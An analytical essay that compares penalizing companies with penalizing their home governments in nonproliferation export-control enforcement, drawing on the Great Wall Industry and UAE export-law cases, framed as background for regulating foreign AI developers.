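# Penalizing companies or their home governments in nonproliferation enforcement, and what the record implies for foreign AI developers

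## Companies, home states and the penalties that reach each

Nonproliferation enforcement is the effort to keep weapons programs from buying abroad what they cannot make at home. Governments require licenses to export certain goods, including dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. They penalize sellers who export without a required license or supply a forbidden buyer. Private companies conduct much of this trade, and each is subject to a government that may have missed, ignored or encouraged the sale. Another state that wants to stop the trade can therefore penalize the company, its government, or both. The same choice now arises with artificial intelligence. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and any international agreement on frontier AI developers (companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level) would need a way to respond to a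 foreign developer that broke its terms.

In a hypothetical sale, a trader in state A sells accelerometers, instruments that help guide missiles and aircraft, to a missile program in state B. The program pays through a bank in state C, and the goods pass through a port there, where the trader keeps a front company, meaning a company that hides who is really buying, selling or paying. State A is the home state because its law governs the trader. State B is the proliferating state, and state C is the host state because the front company operates there.

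State A can prosecute its trader for exporting without a license. State C can seize the crates, close the front company and fine the bank. State B, which ordered the goods, will do nothing. A fourth state with no part in the sale can put the trader, the front company, the bank or the buyer on a sanctions list, or penalize the governments of A and C for letting the goods through. The United States often takes that role, and the UN Security Council can act against any of these parties.

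In April 2026 the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US financial sanctions, acted against suppliers to Iran's missile and drone programs. According to U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Iranian Missile and UAV Procurement Networks*, an Iranian company called Pishgam Electronic Safeh had bought thousands of servomotors of a kind found in downed Shahed-136 attack drones. A Tehran currency exchanger paid Pishgam's suppliers from bank accounts in third countries, and Pishgam's chief executive sent shipments to an address in Dubai. A Turkish textile firm made hundreds of shipments to another Iranian company of cotton linters, the raw material for a compound that improves solid rocket fuel. OFAC penalized the exchanger, the man linked to the Dubai address and the Turkish firm. It announced no penalty on the governments of Türkiye or the United Arab Emirates.

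### Penalties on companies

A company-level penalty targets a named company or person. The best known is an entry on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that may not receive US-controlled goods without a license. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the list, and a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury picks the names. The committee can list a firm without a conviction. BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk* requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the firm has acted against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

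Once a firm is on the Entity List, nobody, inside or outside the United States, may send it the items named in its entry without a license from BIS. In recent entries that usually means every item subject to US export rules, including ordinary commercial goods, and BIS withdraws nearly all the standing exemptions that would otherwise let such goods ship without a license. The entry also sets how BIS will judge license applications. The usual policy is a presumption of denial, so BIS refuses unless the exporter persuades it otherwise. BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) put 32 firms and institutes on these terms or stricter ones in a single notice. One was HAS General Trading, a company in the Emirates, which BIS accused of sending controlled US goods through that country to Iran and Russia.

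The entry does not freeze the firm's bank accounts. It also does not stop the firm from selling, or from buying goods that fall outside US export law. If the accelerometers in the example come from a maker in a fifth country, listing the trader may not affect their supply.

Whether US law applies to a good made abroad can depend on the foreign direct product rule, which brings some of these goods under US law. According to BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the rule covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software. It also covers an item made in a plant where a major component, such as essential production or testing equipment, is itself the direct product of such technology.

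BIS gives some listed firms a "Footnote 4" label, which applies this test to them. First, the item must derive from US technology in listed categories of electronics, computing, telecommunications and encryption. Second, the supplier must know either that the item will go into, or be used to make or develop, a part or equipment that the Footnote 4 firm produces, buys or orders, or that the firm is a party to the deal, for instance as purchaser or end user. Where both conditions hold, a chip foundry outside the United States needs a US license to supply the firm, even if no American company is involved in the order. In the September 2025 notice, BIS gave the label to two Chinese companies, Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and Sino IC Technology, because they were involved in producing high-performance chips, including chips for AI. Two Turkish firms received Footnote 3, a version for suppliers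 to the Russian and Belarusian militaries that covers items derived from a much wider range of US software and technology.

Once OFAC designates the trader, an asset freeze blocks all the trader's property that is in the United States or held by US persons, and whoever holds the property must report it. US persons may not deal with the trader, and neither may anyone whose transaction passes through the United States, such as a payment routed through an American bank. The freeze extends automatically to any company in which blocked persons together own 50 percent or more. BIS (2025) describes a similar ownership rule for the Entity List, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule suspended until January 10, 2027. Civil liability for violating the freeze is strict, so OFAC can fine a violator who did not know that the counterparty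 was blocked.

A US asset freeze takes nothing directly from a trader with no American property. The trader is harmed when others stop dealing with it, and the United States uses secondary sanctions to make foreigners do so. The legal scholar Beaucillon, in *‘Secondary Sanctions’*, defines these as measures that deter third parties from certain relations with a target already under sanctions. A bank in a third country may have no American owner, and its dealings with the trader may be legal there. But if it knowingly handles a significant transaction for the trader, Treasury can bar it from holding a correspondent account, the account at a US bank through which it clears dollars. The bank must weigh one customer against access to the dollar system. Beaucillon calls the loss of such an account "a commercial death sentence for most businesses". The United States may also list the bank itself,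 which exposes the bank's own partners to secondary sanctions. Banks mostly drop the customer before either penalty is imposed.

In European writing, "secondary sanctions" often means any sanction with a contested reach abroad, including ordinary prohibitions that the United States stretches to cover foreign subsidiaries. The narrow sense is more useful here because it covers only penalties on people with no legal tie to the sanctioning state. Most governments regard both kinds of sanction as breaches of their sovereignty.

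The effect of a secondary sanction depends on which targets a government is willing to hit. In August 2026, the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* announced wider sanctions exposure for anyone working in five sectors of Iran's economy, including technology and shipping, and asset freezes on a string of Hong Kong and Chinese companies. Some had bought laser optics and other sensitive equipment for an Iranian defense university, while others had moved the money or handled freight. The package left out major Chinese banks. Business Standard's *Dozens of Chinese, Hong Kong firms hit by Trump admin's Iran sanctions* called sanctioning those banks the far more consequential step and doubted the effect on private firms with little known exposure to the United States.

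A UN designation is the naming of a company or person by the Security Council or one of its committees. Unlike the measures above, it binds every member state and, as Beaucillon notes, overrides conflicting obligations under other treaties. US measures bind people within US jurisdiction and deter others. If the Council designates the trader, state A must freeze the trader's accounts, and state C must freeze those at its bank. Designation requires agreement among the five permanent members, any of which can veto it. Parchin Chemical Industries, which imports and exports chemicals for Iran's defense industry, is under both a US designation and a UN asset freeze. As far as Treasury's account shows, the Turkish cotton supplier two steps down the chain is only a US target, so Turkey has no duty under the Council's list to freeze its accounts.

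Prosecutors can also charge the trader or its executives with a crime, but a conviction requires proof in court and usually custody of the accused.

### Penalties on states

A state-level penalty falls on a government or on all trade with its territory. The oldest kind is cutting off aid or arms. A donor stops its grants, loans or weapons sales to state A, which hurts A's budget and armed forces while the trader goes on working. This works only if A was receiving something it valued. Suspending nuclear or space cooperation is a narrower penalty. It stops reactor fuel, technical exchanges or satellite launches, which gives the agencies running those national projects a reason to press their own government. The suspending state's exporters also lose business. Trade measures such as tariffs and import bans spread the cost most widely, reaching exporters in A who had nothing to do with the accelerometers.

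Country-wide license requirements are the closest to company-level tools, and in US practice they work through the same export control mechanisms. A BIS rule on Iranian drones, for example, requires a license for a set of otherwise lightly controlled goods whenever they are bound for Iran, whether or not a US person is involved. For Russia and Belarus, BIS applies a foreign direct product test much like the one for Footnote 4 firms, but it is based on the item's US origins and its destination, regardless of who will receive it. A buyer in Russia cannot avoid such a rule by registering a new company there, but it can have the goods sent to a front company in a country the rule doesn't cover. Governments sometimes respond by extending the requirement to those countries. BIS did this for AI chips in November 2026, adding Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of diversion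 risk, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

In that last case, the effect of a country-wide rule depends on which state it covers. A requirement on all goods for state B is a blockade of the buyer. The same requirement on state C burdens every importer there, nearly all of them innocent, because of diversions by a few. That gives C's government a reason to police its ports.

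The Entity List also combines the two kinds of penalty. *Temporal Graph Theoretic Analysis of Geopolitical Dynamics in the U.S. Entity List* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) covers 405 official notices going back to 1997 and records, for each entry, both the country under which the firm was listed and the country whose capabilities the United States was trying to restrict. Iran was the target in 15.5 percent of cases but the listed location in only 3.7 percent, while the Emirates was the target in 0.8 percent and the location in 6.0 percent. The most common reason for a listing, at about 35 percent, was evasion or help with supply chains, ahead of work on weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems at 13 percent. The target figures need some caution because a language model inferred them from the text of the notices, and the coding rules assigned a firm's home country as the target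 when the firm was listed for its own misconduct. Still, the figures fit the notices, which describe penalizing a company in one state to restrict a weapons program in another.

A company can even be listed because of its government's conduct. Under the export rules, BIS may act against a firm when the host government persistently fails to cooperate with end-use checks, in which US officials visit to confirm that goods are where the buyer said they would be. BIS acknowledges in the rules that this may be outside the firm's control. The trader's front company in state C could lose access to US goods because officials in C would not schedule an inspection.

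### What a home state owes

State A and its trader can each be at fault without the other. Security Council resolution 1540 requires every state to control exports of goods and materials that could be used in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery, but leaves each government to write its own laws. If A has no licensing system, or has one in law but never checks a shipment, it breaches its own duty, whatever the trader knew or intended.

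The law of state responsibility does not normally attribute a private firm's sale to the state where the firm is based, unless that state directed or controlled the conduct or the seller was in fact an arm of the government. A state that wants to penalize the home state for the sale can try to show that officials there were behind it, which usually takes intelligence the accuser would rather not publish. Or it can show that the home state's export controls were inadequate, which is easier to document but makes for a weaker accusation, since many well-meaning governments miss shipments. A state can also cut its aid without showing either, because no government has a general duty to give aid. It cannot so easily withdraw cooperation it has promised by treaty.

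### Three meanings of "it worked"

Officials and their critics often disagree about whether a penalty worked because they are measuring different things. The narrowest test is whether the trader in state A stopped selling to the program in state B. The law uses roughly this test. BIS may take a firm off the Entity List once it has left the listed activity and is unlikely to return, and U.S. Treasury describes the ultimate goal of sanctions as a change in behavior. By that standard the list has few certified successes, since Lei and colleagues counted 3,547 additions and only 69 removals. But removals are a poor guide to how many companies stopped, because a firm that gives up the trade may never apply to be removed, or may simply close, and the unanimity rule will keep some reformed firms on the list.

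A second test is whether the supply stopped, meaning that the program in B can no longer get accelerometers from anyone. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Business Standard that sanctions on named firms are meaningless because substitutes appear faster than governments can list them. He could be right about the supply even if every firm on the August list went out of business. Sanctions can also hurt a program without stopping its supply, for example if it pays three times the price and waits a year longer for parts. According to Reuters' *US sanctions 10 over allegedly procuring weapons for Iran*, Treasury said that its September 2026 designations were meant to degrade Iran's ability to rebuild its weapons programs and to raise costs for those who help it buy. Brett Erickson, a sanctions consultant, told Reuters that the measures would do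 little to impede Iran's missile and drone launches in the Strait of Hormuz, which is a much harder goal.

Supply is also the hardest of the three to trace to a cause. The United States has been at war with Iran since February 2026 and has been destroying Iranian missile stocks, so a fall in Iranian output this year would be weak evidence of the sanctions' effect. Continued buying can be just as hard to interpret. OFAC first designated Pishgam Electronic Safeh in September 2023 and was still designating its helpers in April 2026, but Treasury's account gives no dates for the helpers' payments and shipments, which may have come before or after the first listing.

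The third test is whether the government changed its controls. State A might pass a licensing law, refuse licenses it used to grant, start prosecuting, or let foreign inspectors in. Such a change could outlast any single company and would cover traders whom no foreign agency has yet noticed. Prosecutions and refused licenses are better evidence of change than a new statute, which may go unenforced. A government can also satisfy a foreign demand without changing its controls. In August 2026 the U.S. Treasury said it would give every country a defined timeline to shut down the Iran-related activity Treasury had identified, and would act itself where a country failed to do so. A host state could comply by closing the firms Treasury identified while leaving its export law, customs inspections and company registry unchanged.

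## The case for penalizing companies

Officials who favor company-level penalties argue first that the penalty should fall on whoever is to blame. The trader in state A chose to sell the accelerometers and kept the money, while the government of A may have known nothing about it. Kan (2009), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, a report for the US Congress, reports that in 2004 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency told senators that Chinese firms were still involved in nuclear and missile programs in Pakistan and Iran, in some cases without their government's knowledge. A tariff on all Chinese exports would have punished factories that had no part in those sales and given Beijing little reason to help find the firms that did. Smith (2017), then the director of OFAC, told a House committee that sanctions are highly effective at changing behavior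 when governments use them "strategically and with precision".

US announcements often include standard language distinguishing sanctioned companies from their governments. The Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act (INKSNA) penalizes foreign suppliers to those three states. When Washington used it against 30 firms and people in ten countries, *Sanctioning Missile Proliferators*, an editorial from the US government's broadcaster, Voice of America, explained that the sanctions "do not apply to these individuals and entities' respective countries or governments". Kan counts 23 occasions by mid-2009 on which the United States had sanctioned Chinese "entities", with more than 30 entities sanctioned in all, and notes each time that the target was not the government.

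Penalizing companies also keeps the cost low for the state that imposes the penalty. In May 2003 the Bush administration banned imports from NORINCO, a Chinese defense conglomerate, for sending missile technology to Iran. NORINCO had been exporting more than $100 million of goods a year to the United States. That September a further penalty on NORINCO, under a different law, would have extended to other Chinese government activity in missiles, electronics, space and military aircraft. By one estimate, it would have stopped $12 billion of imports. The administration waived this wider ban, calling the waiver essential to national security. It renewed the waiver for three and a half years, then made it permanent in March 2007 without pointing to any new Chinese cooperation in return. The ban on NORINCO's own goods stayed in force. Supporters of company-level penalties can fairly argue that a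 government will carry out a penalty that blocks $100 million of imports but will usually back away from one that blocks $12 billion.

Penalizing companies still causes some diplomatic friction. When the United States sanctioned several Chinese businesses in February 2009, China's Foreign Ministry protested that the sanctions could hurt economic cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. But a protest was much easier for the United States to handle than a trade dispute.

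### How the penalty reaches a supplier

The simplest way to hurt a company is to cut it off from something it needs. INKSNA does this narrowly, by denying penalized firms US government contracts, assistance, arms sales and licenses for export-controlled goods, usually for two years. A firm that was receiving none of these loses nothing. In January 2002, for example, the United States used an earlier version of the law to penalize two Chinese equipment companies and a trader named Chen Qingchang over chemical or biological weapons items for Iran. Kan reports that the penalties had no economic effect, because none of the three had any such business with the United States.

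An asset freeze reaches further, mainly through banks. If the bank in state C clears a dollar payment for the trader through New York, the Treasury can fine the bank for an ordinary sanctions violation, and the bank also faces the threat of secondary sanctions. It therefore has a reason to refuse the trader even if the government of C does not object to the trade.

Timofeev (2025), in *U.S. Enforcement of Economic Sanctions*, studied 293 civil penalties that the US Treasury imposed between 2009 and 2025. American firms and their subsidiaries made up three quarters of the cases but paid 4 percent of the total. The 71 foreign companies paid nearly $7 billion. Ten cases, nine of them against large European, British and Swiss banks, accounted for $5.75 billion, mostly for moving dollars on behalf of sanctioned parties. Timofeev concludes that banks are eager to stop suspicious payments because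 they fear such fines, and that they may become the main instrument for enforcing sanctions.

The average fine in those ten cases was $575 million. If a bank earns $500 on a payment and sees a one-in-a-million chance that accepting it will bring a fine of that size, the expected loss is $575, which is more than the fee. This calculation overstates the risk of any single payment, since each of these fines covered many payments. But it explains why banks drop a doubtful customer without waiting for proof.

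Timofeev is a Russian scholar writing in a Russian journal about sanctions that fall mainly on Russia, so he has an obvious interest in finding that sanctions fail. His finding that large firms obey them, including firms in countries neutral or friendly to Russia, is more credible because it goes against that interest. Most of the fines he counts concern Iran, Syria, Cuba or North Korea, and few concern weapons parts.

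### Which suppliers it can move

How a penalty affects a supplier depends on what the supplier knows and wants. Some suppliers are unaware that they are doing anything wrong. Bowen, Stewart and Salisbury (2013), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, found that smaller Chinese firms often knew little about nonproliferation rules, and that much of the trade was in goods just below the point where a license is required. For unaware sellers, the most useful penalty is one on the buyer, because once OFAC has listed an Iranian procurement company or its front company in Dubai, an honest exporter can check the name and refuse the order. Penalizing the seller also alerts it to the problem, but does it much more harm, and a visit from a licensing official might have been enough.

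Timofeev's cases suggest that firms of this kind learn. US authorities classed only 47 of the 293 violations as willful and explicitly described only three as repeat offenses. Since May 2019, 92 of 106 penalized companies have created or improved their compliance procedures. However, a company settling with the Treasury has a strong incentive to promise better procedures, so that last figure is better evidence of promises than of later conduct. Most of these firms are also American and within easy reach of US courts, unlike a metals trader in a Chinese port.

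The indifferent supplier knows or suspects where the goods are going and sells anyway because the sale is profitable. It is likely to sell when the profit exceeds *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that the United States finds out and acts, and *L* is what the supplier would then lose, so a penalty deters only if both numbers are large enough. Criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and in this trade *p* is often low. Timofeev cites two Indian companies that delivered dual-use goods to Russia, KDG Engineering more than 1,500 times and Emsytech more than 800 times. *L* depends on what the supplier has that the United States can reach, which may be a great deal for a satellite company and almost nothing for a two-person trading firm.

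An ideological supplier wants the weapons program to succeed, or regards export controls as an imposition by states that already have the weapons. Losing profit won't deter it, so a penalty can only obstruct it, by making banks refuse its payments and component makers refuse its orders. Much the same is true of an exporter that sells on its government's instructions, since the government makes the decision.

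### China Great Wall Industry Corporation

Great Wall, a Chinese state-owned firm whose business is launching satellites for foreign customers, is the best example of a company that changed under this kind of pressure. The United States penalized it five times over fifteen years, and only the last penalty led to reform that Washington recognized.

In June 1991 and again in August 1993, the United States sanctioned Great Wall and other Chinese aerospace organizations over missile-related transfers to Pakistan. It waived the first penalty in March 1992 and the second in November 1994. Each waiver came within weeks of the Chinese government making or renewing a promise to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of voluntary export guidelines. In September and December 2004, the State Department penalized Great Wall again, both times over Iran, under the law that had shown limited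 effects in the cases of Chen and the equipment companies.

The fifth penalty, imposed on June 13, 2006, was of a different kind. OFAC put Great Wall and its California subsidiary, G.W. Aerospace, on its blocking list for supplying Iran's military with missile-related and dual-use components. It acted under Executive Order 13382, which President Bush had signed in 2005 to freeze the assets of weapons proliferators and their supporters. From that day, no US bank, insurer or satellite maker could deal with the company.

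The listing froze Great Wall's money in US banks, according to *US Removes China Great Wall Industry Corp from Prohibited Parties List* (McClellan, 2008), a post for export compliance staff. *China Slapped for Helping Iran* (2006), a short item on the military news site StrategyPage, called the loss of access to American banks a major obstacle for the company. It said Great Wall had made 24 successful launches for foreign customers, which brought in most of its profits. Neither of the US announcements that later cleared the company gave a figure for its losses from the listing.

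The damage spread to its partners. In August 2006 OFAC listed Great Wall Airlines, a cargo carrier with two Boeing 747s in which Singapore Airlines Cargo held a quarter of the shares. The airline reportedly stopped flying shortly afterward, according to Iran Watch's *Great Wall Airlines*, a profile on a site that tracks suppliers to Iran. OFAC removed it that December after an appeal. Great Wall had been the majority shareholder, but the profile lists another subsidiary of a Chinese state space conglomerate as the 51 percent owner. That change of owner may have helped the appeal.

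According to McClellan, Great Wall first protested, accusing Washington of trying to give American companies an advantage and demanding a correction. On February 12, 2007, eight months after the listing, it stated that it would never trade in missiles and that it put nonproliferation above its commercial interests. The company, also known as CGWIC, describes a compliance system led by a committee of senior managers. Under the committee, an export control office reviews products, handles permit applications, trains staff and inspects the subsidiaries. Each subsidiary's general manager is responsible for its exports, and an export control manager there makes the first check on outgoing goods.

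OFAC removed Great Wall and G.W. Aerospace on June 19, 2008, two years and six days after listing them. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Firm* (2008) gave as the legal ground that the two companies no longer met the order's criteria. OFAC's director, Adam Szubin, called the removal "a great success" and credited a "rigorous and thorough compliance program". The U.S. State Department's *Sanctions Lifted From China Great Wall Industry Corporation* (2008) reported that the company had increased training, strengthened internal controls, and adopted a policy of not dealing with certain countries that pose a proliferation risk. The department said it would keep checking that the company's actions matched its words, and hoped other Chinese firms would do the same. Neither agency announced a fine, an outside monitor or an admission of past sales.

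Great Wall's record after that is short but favorable. Kan's table of US sanctions on Chinese firms, which runs to July 2009, has no new entry for the company, but Iran Watch notes that Japan listed it in 2008 as an entity of concern for missile proliferation. US intelligence told Congress in November 2008 that Chinese firms had kept supplying ballistic missile technology to Iran through 2007. By the tests set out earlier, the penalty changed Great Wall's behavior, but Iran still had other suppliers.

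The sequence supports the idea that losing access to American banks and business partners was what counted, since four lighter penalties on Great Wall had brought no comparable reform. Two other explanations remain possible. First, pressure may have built up over time, because US penalties on other Chinese companies had already hurt Great Wall's launch business. For most of the four years from September 2001, sanctions on two of those companies effectively blocked US licenses to export satellites to China, including for launch there, because the law counts all Chinese government space work as a single "person". Second, Beijing may have pushed its own companies to change. NORINCO had a compliance office by 2007, set up in cooperation with three government agencies, and Kan's table has no new penalty on it after December 2005. NORINCO had faced import bans but no asset freeze, so the similar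 timing could reflect either repeated US penalties or an instruction from Beijing.

### Suppliers with less to lose

Great Wall had an office in Torrance, California, money in American banks, and foreign customers whose satellites could need US export licenses. For a company like that, *L* is large. OFAC listed three other Chinese companies on the same day under the same order. Beijing Alite Technologies does not appear again in Kan's table. The State Department penalized CPMIEC again in April 2007. CPMIEC is a state trading company that belonged to the same aerospace ministry as Great Wall in the 1990s. A New York indictment alleged that LIMMT, a metals trader, kept selling to Iran through front companies until 2008. None of the three had come off the list by mid-2009.

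LIMMT is now the more typical case because most of the trade has moved from large state-owned exporters to small private ones. Bowen and colleagues found that small and medium-sized private firms, often acting as middlemen, had become the main suppliers to prohibited programs, while the big state companies were determined, at least in public, to protect their international business.

Timofeev's second dataset covers these small firms. He counted 976 companies on which the United States imposed secondary sanctions between February 2022 and January 2025 over trade with Russia. China had the most with 283, followed by the Emirates with 125 and Turkey with 118. More than half of the cases involved dual-use goods that Washington considers a high priority, and only 23 involved financial services. About 60 percent of the companies had no website, which suggests that they were set up only to get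 around sanctions. New companies replaced those the United States listed. Timofeev concludes that secondary sanctions probably raise the price of Russia's imports but do not stop them. That conclusion is convenient for a Russian author, but it matches US officials' own claim that their Iran listings add cost and delay.

Timofeev also found no large multinational company among the 976, and takes this as a sign that the threat deters them. Their absence could equally mean that Washington avoids targets whose collapse would hurt its own economy or allies, as it did when it left the major Chinese banks out of the August 2026 package against Iran. Timofeev admits that nobody knows what share of violations his cases represent, and says that learning why companies comply would require interviewing them.

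Enforcement through banks also depends on home governments letting their banks comply. On May 2, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce issued its first order forbidding compliance with certain foreign secondary sanctions, according to CTILS's *U.S. Sanctions Evasion Crackdown*, a legal commentary for Chinese companies. A Chinese bank covered by such an order risks a penalty at home for dropping a sanctioned customer and a U.S. penalty for keeping it.

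Great Wall's example also depended on publicity. Two US agencies explained its removal from the list on the day they announced it, so other firms could see what it had done to get off. Only 18 of the 976 companies in Timofeev's data had come off by January 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC Sanctions Delistings Increasingly Lacking Transparency, Former Official Says* (2025) quotes Gudzowska, a former official, as saying that OFAC is no longer willing to explain removals. She expected listed parties with money to hire lawyers and seek lobbyists close to the administration instead. If she is right, an indifferent supplier that wants to get off the list today has less reason to copy Great Wall's compliance program than to pay for access in Washington.

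## The case for penalizing home governments

The case for penalizing home governments also starts from Timofeev's data, in which new companies easily replaced the listed ones. A trader in state A who loses one company can register another, but every accelerometer exporter there depends on the state's only licensing office, customs service and court system.

A government can refuse a license before the goods ship, open a container, jail an exporter, or extradite him. Foreign agencies can do none of this on another state's territory, so they find sellers one at a time, often after delivery. Supporters of state-level penalties argue that the home government should be penalized because only it can stop all the sellers, including those unknown abroad. The argument applies even if the government did not approve the sale. Some economists similarly argue that liability for an accident should fall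 on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

In a March 2004 New York Times article, Gary Milhollin and Kelly Motz argued that the United States should press governments that tolerated nuclear smuggling, even if that meant withholding aid and arms. They worked at the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a group that campaigns for strict export controls. Earlier that year the world had learned how the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan shipped parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to Libya through Dubai. Milhollin and Motz described how in 2003 customs officials in the Emirates let 66 American high-speed switches, ideal for detonating nuclear weapons, go on to a buyer in Pakistan over Washington's protests. They wanted Dubai "treated like the smugglers it harbors". Their article appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Record of Comments* (2007), a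 file of public responses to a proposed rule.

### The threat to the United Arab Emirates

The United States came close to penalizing the United Arab Emirates in 2007. Dubai suited traffickers well. According to Dunne (2012), in *Strategic Trade Controls in the United Arab Emirates*, foreigners could easily set up a company in one of its free zones, and its port at Jebel Ali had become the region's main transshipment hub. The country had no law controlling exports of dual-use goods. Dunne, a former head of counterproliferation policy at British customs, reports that early in 2006 American officials asked the Emirates to inspect a container on its way to Iran that they suspected held American aluminum sheeting. The Emirates refused, saying it had no legal grounds to search cargo in transit, and suggested that the US Navy intercept the ship or that Washington obtain a Security Council resolution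 banning such goods.

The first American penalty fell on companies. On June 5, 2006, BIS began requiring a license to send any item subject to US export rules to Mayrow General Trading, a Dubai company, or to five related firms and two men. BIS had information that they had acquired electronic parts of a kind used in improvised explosive devices, the homemade bombs that insurgents were using against Coalition troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Federal Register's *General Order Concerning Mayrow General Trading and Related Entities* (2006) lists the same Dubai flat and two shops as addresses for all eight. That September, BIS added nine more names. The Department of Commerce's *Amendment to General Order No. 3* (2006) lists addresses for one of them, Akbar Ashraf Vaghefi, in Berlin and at the same two shops.

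By February 2007, the order had cut 17 buyers off from unlicensed American goods. BIS had not reported in either notice that the trade had stopped, and the Emirates still had no export control law. The trade seems to have continued, because in June 2007 BIS added 16 names, citing "continuing activity" and the risk that affiliates would buy on Mayrow's behalf. *Amendment to General Order No. 3* (Federal Register, 2007) places 12 of the 16 outside the Emirates, in Hong Kong, Malaysia, Iran, Syria and Lebanon. The network may have spread to get around the order, or investigators may have learned more about it.

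Meanwhile Christopher Padilla, the Commerce Department's head of export administration, had been pressing the Emirati government itself. ExportLawBlog's *BIS to UAE* reports a talk in which he complained of an "alarming lack of oversight" and warned that the United States would take unspecified steps unless the country adopted controls within months.

On February 26, 2007, BIS proposed a new Country Group C for "Destinations of Diversion Concern". BIS sorts countries into groups that help determine which goods need a license, and exporters to countries in Group C could expect more license requirements, stricter reviews, and delays while officials checked the buyers. The criteria included heavy transshipment traffic, inadequate controls, and a government unwilling or unable to help intercept shipments. Another criterion was that the government not be directly involved in the diversions, so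 the group was meant for governments that were negligent rather than complicit.

BIS named no country, but few people doubted that it had the Emirates in mind. An export manager at Hittite Microwave, a Massachusetts company, complained that he could not comment without knowing whether his customers were affected. The Wisconsin Project recommended putting the Emirates among the first countries in the group, and argued that this might prompt the country to adopt export controls.

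The Emirates responded two weeks later, on March 12, when the economy minister, Sheikha Lubna al-Qasimi, said that her government was approving an export control law written with the help of the US Commerce Department. She was "very confident" that her country would stay out of the new group, according to Inside Trade's *UAE Develops Export Control Law In Joint Effort With U.S* (2007). She had talks in Washington, and the cabinet approved the draft that month. Padilla then told US officials that they would leave the Emirates out, according to a Financial Times article quoted by Burns (2007) on ExportLawBlog. BIS never created the group.

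The Emirates enacted the law at the end of August. It required a license to export or re-export strategic goods, including dual-use items, and covered the free zones. An offender faced at least a year in prison, a fine of up to 500,000 dirhams (about $140,000), or both, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. Iran's foreign ministry denounced the American pressure behind the law. ExportLawBlog's *UAE Responds to U.S. Pressure and Adopts Export Laws* recounts that an Iranian newspaper warned that the Emirates would not repeat their boom years.

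### Enforcement after the law

Putting the law into practice took far longer. At a workshop that September, Emirati officials asked their American counterparts basic questions, including how to structure a licensing system. They had adopted an old Singaporean control list, which Singapore was about to extend by more than 1,000 items, according to the diplomatic cable *Successful US - UAE Legal/Regulatory Workshop* (U.S. Embassy in Abu Dhabi, 2007). A court dismissed an early prosecution over zirconium, a metal used in nuclear reactors. The judge pointed out that the controls covered zirconium rods, while the item in question was a pipe. In June 2009, while the case was under appeal, a senior Dubai security official told the Americans that confused expert witnesses may have misled the court. In its cable on that meeting, the U.S. Embassy in Abu Dhabi (2009) also reported that the government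 had not yet drafted implementing regulations or set up a licensing authority.

Dunne found that in March 2012 the regulations were still in draft and the control list had not been formally published. The committee administering the law released a cabinet-approved list in July 2020, according to the defense publisher Janes. A 2021 law replaced the original, and detailed regulations followed in 2024, according to ATB Legal's guide for traders, *UAE Sanctions and Export Controls*.

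Some enforcement happened without the new law. Dunne lists other powers that the authorities could use against a suspect trader, such as withdrawing its operating license or canceling its owner's visa, and judges that the gaps had not kept the country from enforcing UN resolutions against Iran. The Emirati ambassador wrote to Washington in September 2008 that hundreds of suspect ships and shipments had been inspected or seized. An Iranian business leader in Dubai said that the law "virtually had no effect" and that moving goods to Iran was easy. Both statements appear in *Export Controls in the United Arab Emirates* (2009), an analysis by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Both men had reasons to shade the truth, since the ambassador was seeking support for a nuclear agreement with the United States and the businessman wanted to protect trade with Iran.

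The most striking enforcement claim is also doubtful. The Stimson Center reports that the government used the law soon after it passed to shut 40 companies that dealt in dual-use goods. In June 2010 the Emirati press also reported the closing of more than 40 companies, but Dunne traced that report to 41 bank accounts, which the authorities had closed under laws on money laundering and terrorist finance. His correction does not disprove the earlier figure, but the Stimson Center names none of the 40 companies.

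The UAE enacted a statute within six months of the American threat but still lacked a working license system five years later. *Moving up the Country Ladder* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) reports that BIS moved the country into a favorable group in July 2026. Emirati companies nevertheless remain common on US lists, as the recent cases against HAS General Trading and Pishgam's Dubai contact showed.

### What else could explain the law

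Dunne writes that the February 2007 proposal is widely considered the tipping point, and Stimson Center calls the threat arguably Washington's most effective public measure. But the Emirates had started on an export law well before then. The Security Council adopted resolution 1540 in April 2004, and that December the Emirates told the Council's committee that it expected to complete a draft law "in the very near future". A dispute over jurisdiction may explain the delay, judging by the title of a leaked November 2004 cable, U.S. Embassy in Abu Dhabi's *Federal Export Control Law Stalled by Internal Jurisdiction Fight* (2004). The country is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own customs administration.

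In December 2006 the Council also required every state to keep listed nuclear and missile goods from reaching Iran, which was roughly what the Emirates had asked for in the aluminum dispute. It tightened those sanctions in March 2007, the month the cabinet approved the draft. To obey the Council, the Emirati government now needed legal power to stop shipments, regardless of what Washington did.

These other causes explain why a draft existed, but they explain less well why it sat for more than two years and then went through the cabinet within weeks of the American notice. The most plausible reading is that the threat determined the timing. The government also amended the law within a year, which suggests to Dunne that it had rushed the first version to relieve the pressure.

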